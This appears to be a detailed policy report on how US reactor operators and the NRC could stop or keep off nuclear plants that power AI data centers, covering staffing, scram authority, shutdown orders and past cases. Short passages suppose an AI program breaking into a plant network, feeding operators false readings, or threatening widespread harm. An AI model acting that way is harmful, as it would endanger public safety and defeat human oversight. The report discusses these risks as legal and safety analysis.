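| One month under the limits used during the pandemic | 10 people | 13 people |
| Indefinitely, at an average of 54 hours a week | 14 people | 17 people |

This leaves out vacations, illness, training and the other jobs that license holders do. The NRC staff's usual standard for existing plants is enough license holders for five shift rotations, which comes to 20 at Crane and 25 at Susquehanna. US plants have roughly 40 to 50 per reactor. If Crane had 45, then 31 could refuse to work and the other 14 could barely keep it running, as long as at least seven of them were senior operators.

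Managers can waive an individual's hours limit only under four conditions, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. A senior manager or shift manager must determine that the waiver is needed to prevent or deal with a condition adverse to safety, or to maintain security, so keeping Amazon supplied with power wouldn't be a sufficient reason. A supervisor must also assess the person face to face.

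During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC gave plants temporary exemptions from many of the rules on work hours. Under the standard terms, operators could work up to 86 hours in seven days and up to 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts, with at least six days off in every 30. Plants also prepared to house essential staff on site so that a local outbreak wouldn't leave the control room unstaffed.

The NRC has since proposed making this kind of flexibility permanent. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when unavoidable external conditions force staff to remain on site. A hurricane or an epidemic would fit that description fairly well, but a lockout would be harder to justify because the company would have chosen it. It is less clear how the NRC would treat a strike.

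### Strikes and lockouts

Workers at privately owned nuclear plants can generally strike once their contract and any no-strike clause in it have expired. Many licensed operators belong to unions, but shift supervisors often don't, and their senior licenses allow them to take over the controls.

The NRC stays neutral in labor disputes but has inspection procedures for strikes and lockouts. Before a contract expires, inspectors review the company's plan for running the plant without its union workforce. They check that it provides enough qualified people for the control room, the fire brigade and other essential jobs, and that staff and supplies can get through the gates. If a strike or lockout begins, inspectors check whether the company is following the plan, and they monitor the plant again when the regular workers return.

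In June 2012, Entergy locked out about 250 members of the Utility Workers Union at Pilgrim, a single-reactor plant in Massachusetts, after contract talks broke down. Managers and replacement workers kept the plant generating electricity while NRC inspectors monitored it, though the union questioned whether the replacements were qualified. The union members returned after about a month under a new contract.

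The company started this stoppage, which suggests it was confident it could manage without its regular workforce for a while. Pilgrim is also weak evidence about what would happen if the senior operators and managers refused to work too. No US company has had to run a commercial reactor after nearly all its license holders walked out, and under the staffing rules a company probably couldn't do so for long.

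Operators who wanted to keep a reactor off would therefore need almost all their colleagues to join them, including many of the supervisors. They would also need to hold out without pay for longer than it took the company to train replacements, which could be two years. Any who lost their jobs would also lose their licenses.

### The authority to shut the reactor down

Stopping a reactor takes far less cooperation than keeping it off. An operator can scram it from the control room within seconds without asking a manager first.

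This authority comes mainly from each plant's written procedures. The 1976 industry standard ANSI N18.7 requires those procedures to give operators the authority and responsibility to shut the reactor down when they determine that its safety is in jeopardy. Operators must also shut it down if a reading passes the limit for an automatic scram and the automatic system hasn't acted. The NRC endorsed the standard in its guidance, and plants committed in their licensing documents to follow it or a later version.

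Operators train for this regularly on the simulator. Emergency procedures list the readings that require an immediate scram, and instructors teach operators to shut the reactor down if they are unsure whether it is under control. A needless scram costs money and puts some strain on the equipment, but keeping the reactor running could damage the core.

Companies have a financial reason to discourage unnecessary shutdowns, and operators can feel that pressure. In March 2016, the NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. Some believed that managers outside the control room had too much influence over their decisions. Operators have the authority to shut down a reactor, but those who expect trouble for using it may wait longer than they should under the procedures.

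Under section 211 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act, a company may not punish an employee for reporting a safety problem, or for refusing to do something that breaks nuclear safety law after telling the employer why it is illegal. An employee who is punished anyway has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and may win reinstatement and back pay. The law covers an operator who refuses to start a reactor with a broken safety system, but it wouldn't normally cover one who refuses because of what a customer plans to do with the electricity.

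### Shutdown clocks

Most required shutdowns are slower than a scram. The technical specifications list the equipment that must be working while a reactor runs and how long the company has to repair each item. If a repair isn't finished in time, the operators must shut the reactor down by a set deadline.

For example, if one of a plant's emergency diesel generators breaks down, the standard specifications allow 72 hours for repairs, although many plants have permission to take up to 14 days. If the repair isn't finished in time, a pressurized water reactor has six hours to stop the chain reaction and 36 hours, counted from the same moment, to cool down fully. Under the 72-hour limit, the reactor would stop no later than 78 hours after the breakdown.

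When a combination of failures has no repair time of its own, a general rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies. The table gives the standard deadlines, all counted from when the rule takes effect, though individual plants' specifications can differ.

| Deadline | Boiling water reactor, such as Susquehanna | Pressurized water reactor, such as Crane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begin action to shut down | Begin action to shut down |
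| 7 hours | Reactor at very low power, normally with the generator off the grid | Chain reaction stopped, reactor still hot |
| 13 hours | Chain reaction stopped, reactor still hot | Reactor partly cooled |
| 37 hours | Reactor water at or below about 200°F | Reactor water at or below about 200°F |

More serious problems have shorter deadlines. If a boiling water reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, such as the maximum pressure in its cooling system, the standard specifications give operators two hours to bring it back within the limits and insert all the control rods.

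The senior operator on shift usually decides whether a piece of equipment still counts as working, and so whether a time limit for repair or shutdown starts. Engineers can advise and managers can argue, but the senior operator is responsible for the decision. This gives senior operators a lawful way to begin a shutdown even when nothing requires an immediate scram. But they can't easily invent a fault, because other staff test the equipment, the company records the results, and NRC inspectors based at the plant can examine both.

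The NRC can also briefly hold off on enforcing a deadline if the company shows that the plant can keep running safely. A company might ask for this when a repair is nearly finished. Most of these shutdowns come with hours or days of warning, so PJM's dispatchers have time to arrange other supplies, and a data center on the grid would be even less likely to lose power than after a sudden trip.

### Breaking the license conditions in an emergency

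Section 50.54(x) allows the company to depart from a license condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious lawful alternative that would protect people equally well. Under paragraph (y), at least a senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it.

An operator rarely needs these paragraphs to stop a reactor, because an ordinary shutdown doesn't violate the license. They matter more after the shutdown, when the crew might have to use a pump in a way the technical specifications prohibit, or override an automatic system that is making things worse. If the company departs from the specifications this way, it must tell the NRC within an hour.

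They also don't give operators a general right to act for the public good. An operator who believed that an AI system in a distant data center was dangerous couldn't easily use paragraph (x) to justify violating the plant's license. The NRC wrote that paragraph for emergencies at the plant, and cutting the plant's output probably wouldn't stop the data center.

### What happens to an operator who misuses this authority

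Suppose a licensed operator at Susquehanna scrams a reactor that has nothing wrong with it, to protest against Amazon's use of AI. The reactor stops, and the rest of the crew follow the normal procedures to keep it cool. The company must report an unplanned scram to the NRC within four hours and find out what caused it. Control room computers record when each switch moved, and other people would have been in the room, so the operator would have trouble blaming the scram on an equipment fault.

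Talen could remove the operator from duty and cancel their access to the plant the same day. The NRC could suspend or revoke the operator's license and bar them from other licensed nuclear work. Other operators could restart the reactor once the company had confirmed it was safe, probably within a few days.

The operator could also face criminal charges. Section 236 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly interrupt a nuclear plant's normal operation through unauthorized use of its controls, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A licensed operator might argue that the license authorized them to use the switch. Prosecutors would reply that it authorized them to do so only for safety, and the operator's stated reason would then be strong evidence for the prosecution.

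Congress added this section in 1980, after two employees at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a corrosive chemical on unused fuel. They said they wanted to expose poor security and safety, but a jury convicted them under state law. Their case involved physical damage, which a scram wouldn't normally cause, but it shows that claiming to act in the public interest may not persuade a court.

An operator who honestly thinks the reactor is unsafe is in a very different position from one who shuts it down for political reasons, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Under the procedures, operators are supposed to act before they are certain, and punishing them for reasonable mistakes would discourage others from acting in time. Cases would be harder if an operator had both a plausible safety concern and a political motive. Investigators would then have to judge whether the readings justified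 a shutdown.

Refusing to work carries much less legal risk than misusing the controls. An operator can decline to come in, or hand over to a qualified replacement and resign. Walking away from the panels without a replacement would break NRC rules and might endanger the plant, so even a crew that wanted to leave immediately would first have to hand over, or shut the reactor down and keep it cool.

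### AI tools and the controls

US nuclear plants were using AI for a lot of work in 2026, but mostly in offices. The American Nuclear Society's *What’s reshaping nuclear licensing and compliance today?* (2026) lists document drafting, environmental reviews, engineering evaluations and configuration management (keeping a plant's records consistent with its equipment). Diablo Canyon in California uses an AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search its technical documents. Other plants use software from Nuclearn to sort staff reports of equipment problems.

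No AI system can hold an operator license, because Part 55 provides licenses only for individuals, who have to pass a medical examination and written and operating tests. The licensing requirement still allows a machine to adjust the reactor, as automatic systems have done for decades. Crane's original design included an Integrated Control System that adjusted the control rods, water supply and turbine together to match the output the operators had chosen. Operators supervised it and could take over by hand.

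Several other rules make it hard to connect an AI system to the controls of an existing plant. A company needs NRC approval for changes that could significantly increase the risk of an accident or create a new kind of malfunction. Equipment that performs safety functions must meet strict standards for design, testing and independence, so that one fault can't disable every layer of protection. Those standards would be very hard to meet with an AI model whose responses its designers can't fully predict.

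Cybersecurity rules create a physical barrier as well. Plants have to protect the digital equipment that affects safety, and many use devices that let data flow out of the control network but not back in. An AI program in an office can then analyze temperatures and pressures from the reactor without being able to send it a command. The program could still give the operators bad advice, such as a mistaken assessment of whether a pump is working. The senior operator would have to notice the error or have someone test the pump.

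The NRC's 2023 plan for AI described possible uses ranging from software that gives people insights to fully autonomous systems. The office tools are near the less autonomous end. An AI system could take over much more of the routine control work while a plant still met the minimum staffing numbers. Licensed operators could then still stop the reactor, but they would have less practice running it and might find it harder to recognize when they should step in.

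### The proposed changes to operator licensing

In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations under docket NRC-2025-1138. The proposal follows Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency to overhaul its rules. It would apply to both existing and new plants. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists Parts 50 and 55 among the regulations the proposal would amend.

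*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) summarizes ten groups of changes. The one for the control room would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". That change concerns how people get their licenses. It isn't evidence that the NRC would reduce the number of staff required on each shift or let software replace them. Comments were due by November 9, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Revives 'Department of War' for Faster Nuclear Reactor Approvals* (2026). The existing requirements stay in force until a final rule takes effect.

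Changes to licensing could reduce operators' leverage even if the staffing table stayed the same. If training and licensing took one year instead of two, replacements for a crew that refused to work would arrive in half the time. Letting operators use one license at several similar plants would have a larger effect, because a company with a big fleet, such as Constellation, could bring in a crew from another plant within days.

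## How the NRC orders a plant to shut down

The NRC usually takes days to act, but it can keep a reactor off for years. It can't shut down a reactor remotely, so the plant's operators have to carry out its orders. Operators can also stop a reactor themselves in seconds, but they would struggle to keep it off.

### How the NRC learns of a problem

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors working full time at every operating plant. They have access to the control room, the equipment and the maintenance records. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls them the agency's "essential eyes and ears". *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC began stationing two at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident, when its main focus moved from licensing reactors to watching how companies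 ran them.

Resident inspectors can't work the controls because they aren't licensed operators at the plant. An inspector who finds something dangerous tells the shift manager and phones the NRC's regional office. Specialists from the regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

Companies have to report many problems themselves. For example, they must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of various less serious events. Workers, contractors and members of the public can also report a concern, which the NRC calls an allegation. If the facts are unclear, the NRC can send the company a demand for information, which the company must answer under oath, normally within 20 days.

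The NRC grades inspection findings by their importance to safety, from green (lowest) through white and yellow to red (highest). A plant with several serious findings gets more inspections. If its performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC can order it to shut down.

### Calls and letters before an order

The NRC often gets a company to shut down a reactor without issuing an order. NRC staff phone the company, explain the problem and ask what it intends to do. The company knows that an order may follow, and it may prefer to shut the reactor down voluntarily.

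The next step is often a confirmatory action letter, in which the NRC records what the company has agreed to do. The letter isn't legally binding in the way an order is, but a company that breaks its promise can expect an order. In March 2012, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter to Southern California Edison after a tube leaked in a steam generator at the San Onofre plant. Both reactors were already off, and the company agreed not to restart them without the NRC's permission. The company closed the plant for good in June 2013 without ever receiving a shutdown order.

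In July 1983, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 30 days for inspections of their cooling pipes, after finding cracks at similar plants. According to an anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*, the companies running them had turned down repeated requests to shut down voluntarily.

### What an order requires and who signs it

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order* (Section 2.202 of the NRC's regulations), an order must describe the alleged violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it, and state what the NRC proposes to do and when the order takes effect. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. Other people whom the order might harm can also ask for one.

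Federal law normally requires an agency to warn a license holder in writing, and give it a chance to fix the problem, before suspending or revoking its license. The NRC can skip these steps and make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful, but it must give its reasons in the order.

The five commissioners who run the NRC don't have to vote on each order. Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's office of reactor regulation, signed the 1979 orders. Victor Stello, the agency's top staff official, wrote the order that shut Peach Bottom in 1987, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

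### How a company can challenge an order

A company that objects to an immediate order must shut down the reactor first and challenge the order afterward. It can ask the presiding officer, usually a licensing board, to set aside the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". A licensing board has three members. One must be qualified to run administrative hearings, and the other two usually have technical expertise.

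The NRC staff have five days to respond to the company's request. The company has to produce evidence against the order, but the staff must then persuade the board that there is adequate evidence for it. The NRC set out these requirements in a 2015 rule, *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*. The board can't suspend the order while it decides. Even if the board rules for the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the matter.

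The full hearing on whether the order was justified can take months. The board can delay it for good cause, such as a criminal investigation that a hearing might disrupt. The company can then appeal to the commissioners and, after their final decision, to a federal court of appeals. If the board upholds the order's immediate effect, the company can challenge that ruling in court without waiting for the full hearing.

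A court can suspend or overturn an order, but judges usually defer to the NRC on technical questions such as whether a pipe might break. They are more skeptical of the NRC's claims about its legal authority, so an order based on a new reading of the law would be easier to challenge.

### How operators carry out the order

An NRC official usually phones the company before sending the order. Company executives pass the instruction to the plant, where the senior operator on shift directs the shutdown. The crew lowers the reactor's power over several hours, disconnects the generator, inserts the remaining control rods and begins cooling the reactor. The crew also keeps the grid operator informed.

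The 1979 and 1987 orders allowed 48 and 36 hours to shut down. A similar order to Susquehanna would give PJM's dispatchers time to prepare, and a campus still on the isolated direct supply could use that time to arrange grid power or fuel for its generators. The NRC could demand a faster shutdown in an emergency, but by then the operators should normally have scrammed the reactor themselves.

### What happens if the company refuses

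The NRC can fine a company up to $372,240 for each violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If Talen kept both Susquehanna reactors running after being ordered to shut them down, it could be fined up to about $744,000 a day for one violation per reactor. That is less than the $1.7 million or more a day it would spend to replace Amazon's full supply. The NRC could charge Talen with several violations at once, but fines alone might not make a company obey.

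Other penalties are harder to treat as a business cost. The Attorney General can ask a federal court to order the company to comply, and executives who defied the court could go to jail for contempt. Willfully violating certain NRC orders is also a crime under the Atomic Energy Act, normally punishable by up to two years in prison. The NRC could also revoke the plant's license, and it is illegal to run the reactor without one.

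A company that defied a shutdown order would also need its operators to keep the reactor running. Operators who agreed would risk their licenses and possible prosecution, while federal law would generally protect those who refused. No company is known to have openly kept a commercial reactor running after the NRC ordered it shut. If the operators did keep it running, the NRC has no crew of its own to send in, and federal marshals wouldn't know how to shut the reactor down safely.

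### The legal grounds in the Atomic Energy Act

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* contains the Act's sections on revocation, continued operation and hearings, which support these powers. The U.S. Code also sets out the wartime powers.

| Section | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | The NRC can issue orders about nuclear material and how companies run their plants | To protect health, reduce danger to life or property, or promote the common defense and security |
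| 186 | The NRC can revoke a license | After a false statement, a violation, or the discovery of conditions that would have justified refusing the license |
| 188 | The NRC can have a plant run after revoking its license | When "public convenience and necessity" or the NRC's own production program requires it |
| 189 | People whose interests a licensing decision may affect can get a hearing, and courts can review final orders | When the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a license |
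| 108 | The NRC can suspend any license, or order a plant to run | When Congress has declared war or a national emergency, and the NRC finds the step necessary for the common defense and security |

Section 186 also allows the NRC to take back a plant's nuclear material after revoking its license. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public health and safety, it can enter the plant and run it before going through the usual procedures. It must pay the owner for using the plant.

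The NRC (1989) said it had only limited authority to make an unwilling company generate electricity. It had never used the powers in sections 108, 186 and 188 to operate a plant, and Congress had provided no money to compensate the owners. The NRC would probably also have to rely on the plant's existing operators.

Section 108 requires a declaration by Congress. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often under other laws, but those declarations don't meet this requirement. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Act.

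### Could the NRC shut a reactor because of an AI system?

Suppose the NRC had good evidence that an AI system in a data center was about to cause widespread harm, and it ordered the reactor supplying the data center to shut down, even though the plant was in good condition. Neither the NRC nor any court is known to have ruled on whether the Act allows such an order.

The best argument for the NRC is that the Act's wording is broad. The First Circuit noted in *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969) that the Act defines 29 terms but not the public's "health" or "safety". It does define "common defense and security", but only as that of the United States. Section 161 mentions danger to life or property, not just danger from radiation. An AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon, or disable the power grid, would threaten all these things on an ordinary reading of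 the words.

Courts have also recognized that Congress left the agency a lot of discretion. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit called the regulatory scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency. A later case allowed the NRC to consider harm unrelated to radiation. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Serv. Co. of N.H. v. NRC*, the court accepted that the NRC could attach environmental conditions to a nuclear plant's license, including conditions on its transmission lines.

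The main arguments against this come from the same two early cases. New Hampshire wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to consider whether warm water from a nuclear plant would damage the Connecticut River. The First Circuit was sympathetic but concluded from the Act's history that Congress had confined the agency to protecting people from radiation hazards. If warm water from the reactor was outside the agency's authority, harm from a customer's computers would be even harder to bring within it.

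In *Siegel*, a Miami resident argued that the agency should consider a possible attack from Cuba before allowing two reactors nearby. The court ruled that the agency didn't have to. In the judges' view, Congress had used "public health and safety" mainly to mean protection from industrial accidents at the plant. "Common defense and security" covered matters such as keeping nuclear material and classified information from unauthorized people and ensuring the military had enough nuclear material.

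*Siegel* is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the court decided that the agency could leave enemy attacks out of its licensing decisions, but not whether it could have included them. The transmission line case doesn't help the NRC much either. The court relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environment, and no similar law requires the NRC to consider what customers do with electricity.

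Recent Supreme Court decisions make a broad reading of the NRC's authority harder to defend. Since 2022, the Court has required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance. In 2024, it told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. The NRC could answer that Congress deliberately gave it discretion, but deciding which computing is too dangerous to power is very different from the work it has done since 1975.

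The order would also do little to reduce the danger, since the data center would probably keep running on grid or backup power. A court could reasonably ask why the government had shut a safe reactor instead of ordering the owner to turn the computers off. The NRC would probably lose if it relied on the ordinary sections of the Act.

The company would have to obey an immediate order while challenging it, so even a legally weak order might keep a reactor off for days or weeks before a court stepped in.

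Section 108 gives the NRC a stronger argument, because it lets the agency suspend licenses for the common defense and security even if nothing is wrong at the plant. But it applies only if Congress has declared war or a national emergency, and if Congress were alarmed enough by AI to do that, it could instead pass a law closing the data center.

The NRC's authority would be much clearer if the AI system threatened the reactor. For example, an AI program that broke into a plant's computer network might interfere with safety equipment or give operators false readings. The NRC could then order a shutdown for ordinary nuclear safety reasons, whether the attacker was a person or a program.

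### The five plants shut in March 1979

In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because the engineering firm Stone & Webster had added up earthquake forces incorrectly. The firm had used a computer program to check whether the pipes in safety systems would survive an earthquake. The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia.

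An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at the same time. The program calculated the force from each movement and added the two together with their plus and minus signs, so forces in opposite directions offset each other. If the horizontal shaking put 100 units of force on a pipe support and the vertical shaking put 80 units on it in the opposite direction, the program would calculate a total of only 20.

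In a real earthquake, the two movements don't stay in step, and at some moments both forces can push the same way. Adding their sizes gives 180. The method that had become common by 1979 takes the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(100² + 80²) ≈ 128

In this example, the program would have understated the force by a factor of more than six. The actual errors varied from pipe to pipe.

A review of the stress caused by an overweight valve revealed the problem. The NRC was later troubled by how long it had taken to find and correct, but the staff moved quickly once they understood it. Beaver Valley's owner explained the error at a meeting on March 8 and stopped the reactor the next day. NRC staff phoned Surry's owner on March 9 and 11 and spent three days at Stone & Webster's offices checking calculations.

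On March 13, the NRC ordered the company to have Surry 1 in cold shutdown, with the reactor stopped and cooled down, within 48 hours of receiving the order (Denton, 1979). Surry 2 was already off for repairs to its steam generators, so its order required it to stay off. To get the orders lifted, the company had to recalculate the forces with a correct program and fix any parts that didn't meet the engineering code.

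The NRC was concerned that one earthquake could both break the pipes that cooled the reactor and disable the emergency cooling system. According to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, Denton had told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants' design limit was roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per year at each site. But badly supported pipes could have failed in a weaker, more likely earthquake. The NRC had no evidence that any pipe was about to break, but it shut the reactors because it no longer trusted the calculations.

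| Reactor | Order lifted or operation allowed | Time since March 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | May 24, 1979 | 72 days |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August 1979 | about five months |
| FitzPatrick | August 14, 1979 | 154 days |
| Surry 1 | August 22, 1979 | 162 days |

Surry 2 stayed shut down longer because of its steam generator work. Maine Yankee restarted sooner, partly because the error affected only 19 lines of pipe there, far fewer than the NRC had first thought.

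The NRC found the same mistake at many other plants but didn't order them all to shut down. Most had the mistake in only a few systems and kept running while their owners corrected the calculations. The owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina shut them down voluntarily. The NRC dealt with Salem 1 in New Jersey through an Immediate Action Letter, an early version of today's confirmatory action letter. The accident at Three Mile Island unit 2 began 15 days after the five orders, and in July the NRC ordered unit 1, now called Crane, to stay shut down.

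### Peach Bottom and the sleeping operators

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a report that operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. By March 31, its investigators had confirmed enough of this for the agency to order the plant to shut down unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling, and neither reactor could restart without the NRC's permission.

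Investigators found that operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or failed to pay attention over at least five months, mostly on the night shift. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that at least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once. Another time, several operators were playing video games around a personal computer. The NRC concluded that plant managers either knew about this and tolerated it or should have known.

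The NRC shut down the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the people running it would keep the public safe. The presence of licensed operators is supposed to provide that assurance. When it didn't, the NRC was willing to lose the plant's entire output, even though nothing in the notice suggests that equipment had failed.

The NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In practice, the NRC reviewed the company's improvement plan, carried out several inspections and held public meetings. The company found that its maintenance backlog was larger than it had realized, and spent much of the shutdown reducing it.

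In April 1989, the commissioners voted three to none to let Peach Bottom restart, with one absent and one abstaining because he had served on the company's board. The company had retrained its operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Of the 39 control room operators then at the plant, 24 had worked there when the NRC issued the order. The plant was expected to take several more months to return to full power.

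The shutdown cost the company about $250 million for replacement power, changes to the plant and its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The fine was about half a percent of that total. Most of the NRC's financial power over a company comes from its ability to keep a reactor shut down while the company buys replacement power.

In both cases, the NRC gave the companies a day or two to shut down, then made the restart depend on work that took months or years. The cases suggest it would do the same today with a plant that supplies a data center.

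### Asking the NRC to shut a plant

Under section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, anyone can ask the agency to suspend or revoke a plant's license. The petition must state the requested action and the facts that support it. The director of the responsible NRC office then either starts a proceeding or explains in writing why not.

A petitioner can do little after a refusal. The commissioners have 25 days to review the decision on their own initiative, but they don't accept appeals from petitioners. Courts have usually declined to review these refusals because the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a decision not to take enforcement action is normally up to the agency.

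No reliable success rate is available for these petitions, and any count would depend on how it classified partial successes and petitions that the NRC denied after the company had already fixed the problem. Requests for an immediate shutdown have almost always failed.

A petition can still draw attention to a problem. In 1991, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a New England group petitioned the NRC to shut Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts because they feared that years of radiation had made its reactor vessel brittle. The commissioners refused to order an immediate shutdown, but on October 1 the owner stopped the reactor after hearing that NRC staff would recommend one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*. The reactor never restarted. The petition's effect on the outcome is unclear because NRC staff had their own concerns about the vessel.

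Someone worried about an AI system at Amazon could file a petition against Susquehanna, but the NRC would almost certainly reject it as outside the agency's authority unless the petition described a danger to the plant.

### The cuts to safety inspections in 2026

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspection time at a typical reactor by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The reduction includes savings the NRC had already approved in 2025 and cuts to security inspections that the staff were proposing separately.

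The commissioners approved the safety changes on March 25, with some amendments. The adopted plan keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. Its main changes affect the specialist inspections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

| Inspection | Before or as proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year; staff proposed 175 | 175 hours every three years |
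| How the company finds and fixes its own problems | Team of four every two years; staff proposed ending the separate team visit | Team of two every three years, with a narrower scope |
| Three emergency preparedness inspections | Every year | Every two years |
| Radiation protection | Seven procedures | Four procedures |
| Operators' continuing training and tests | Every two years | Every two years, with a narrower scope |

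The new engineering inspection averages about 58 hours a year, 79% less than before. The commissioners therefore cut engineering inspection time further than their staff had proposed, but they kept a team inspection the staff wanted to drop. The final total may not be exactly 1,245 hours, though the NRC still gave the overall reduction as 38%.

Inspectors will also write fewer findings because the NRC has raised the threshold for recording minor problems. Companies must still correct violations below that threshold. In January, the commissioners had separately decided that several white findings together would no longer raise a plant's level of oversight. A white finding that the company itself identifies no longer counts toward its plant's rating.

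The NRC says the cuts are justified because 25 years of inspection results show that plants have become safer and that some inspections take a lot of time but find very little. Commissioner David Wright wrote in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the staff's proposals were based on strong analysis. Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, the two commissioners appointed by President Biden, also voted for them. Congress had asked in 2024 for a more efficient inspection program, and Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens.

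Some people have also long argued that too much inspection can distract companies from more important safety work. In 1994, consultants hired by several nuclear companies found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, according to Longstreth and colleagues. In the consultants' survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. The NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

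An inspection that rarely finds anything may still be useful, which weakens the case for the cuts. A company might maintain its equipment carefully because it expects an engineering team every year, and be less careful if the team comes every three years. It is hard to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk using inspection results. The inspection of how companies fix their own problems has produced more findings than any other, so it is a strange place to save time, although the commissioners rejected the deeper cut.

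Longstreth and colleagues support making the NRC more efficient but warn about "overcorrection". They note that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticized the agency for focusing on licensing at the expense of safety. In *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the record of the March decision, the commissioners tell staff to prepare inspectors for other work as the agency's resources shift "from oversight to licensing". Today's plants have much better safety records and each still has its resident inspectors, so the shift doesn't mean the NRC is repeating that mistake. However, the agency will have fewer specialists checking whether those records stay good.

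The cuts could make problems harder to discover and prove, though they don't change the NRC's legal power to shut a plant. Peach Bottom's operators slept on duty for months before someone reported them, even though NRC inspectors were based at the plant. Fewer inspection hours might not matter much in a case like that, where the agency depended on a tip. Finding hidden engineering errors, such as those behind the 1979 orders, is more likely to require specialists with time to look for them.

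The commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months, and a wider assessment of how all the recent changes affect oversight. If safety gets significantly worse, staff can increase inspections again without waiting for another vote.

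## The Crane restart and the NRC's power to withhold permission

Three Mile Island unit 1, now called Crane, has twice needed the NRC's permission to start again. After the 1979 accident at unit 2, the NRC kept unit 1 off for more than six years, although it was undamaged. Its owner closed it in 2019, and Constellation now wants to restart it under a contract with Microsoft. The NRC has more control over a reactor that needs permission to restart than over one already running, because the reactor stays off until the agency agrees.

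### Why unit 1 stayed shut after the accident

Metropolitan Edison, which ran both units, had shut down unit 1 for refueling about six weeks before the accident. On July 2, 1979, the NRC ordered the company to keep it shut down. The commissioners lacked "requisite reasonable assurance" that it could run safely and wanted a public hearing before any restart, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985).

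At Three Mile Island, the commissioners were concerned about the reactor's design, but they also doubted the company's management and its operator training. They told a licensing board to examine both, along with emergency planning and whether the cleanup of unit 2 could endanger unit 1. By contrast, the NRC let Rancho Seco in California, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, resume operating in 1979 without waiting for a hearing.

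The commissioners expected the board to decide in just under a year, but the case took nearly six years, with 13 parties and more than 155 days of hearings.

### The cheating on operator exams

In April 1981, two shift supervisors at unit 1 cheated on the NRC's exam for senior operators. The consultant who graded it for the NRC noticed that some of their answers were identical. Both admitted cheating and resigned at the company's request. Kenneke (1982) summarized the case for the commissioners in *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*.

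The licensing board reopened its hearings that October and appointed a special master, Gary Milhollin, to take evidence. Two other operators had given nearly identical answers on the company's weekly quizzes, including some that were wrong in the same way. Three people had misspelled "challenge" as "challange" on another quiz, and the board concluded that two of them had worked together. An engineer volunteered that he had probably answered an exam question for someone at the coffee machine, but said he couldn't remember who.

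Milhollin wanted the two supervisors prosecuted and the two quiz cheaters barred from operating unit 1. The board proposed only a two-week unpaid suspension for the quiz cheaters and, for the company, a fine and stricter checks on training. It estimated that about 10% of the operators had cheated, which left enough properly trained people to run the reactor. It ruled in favor of a restart in July 1982.

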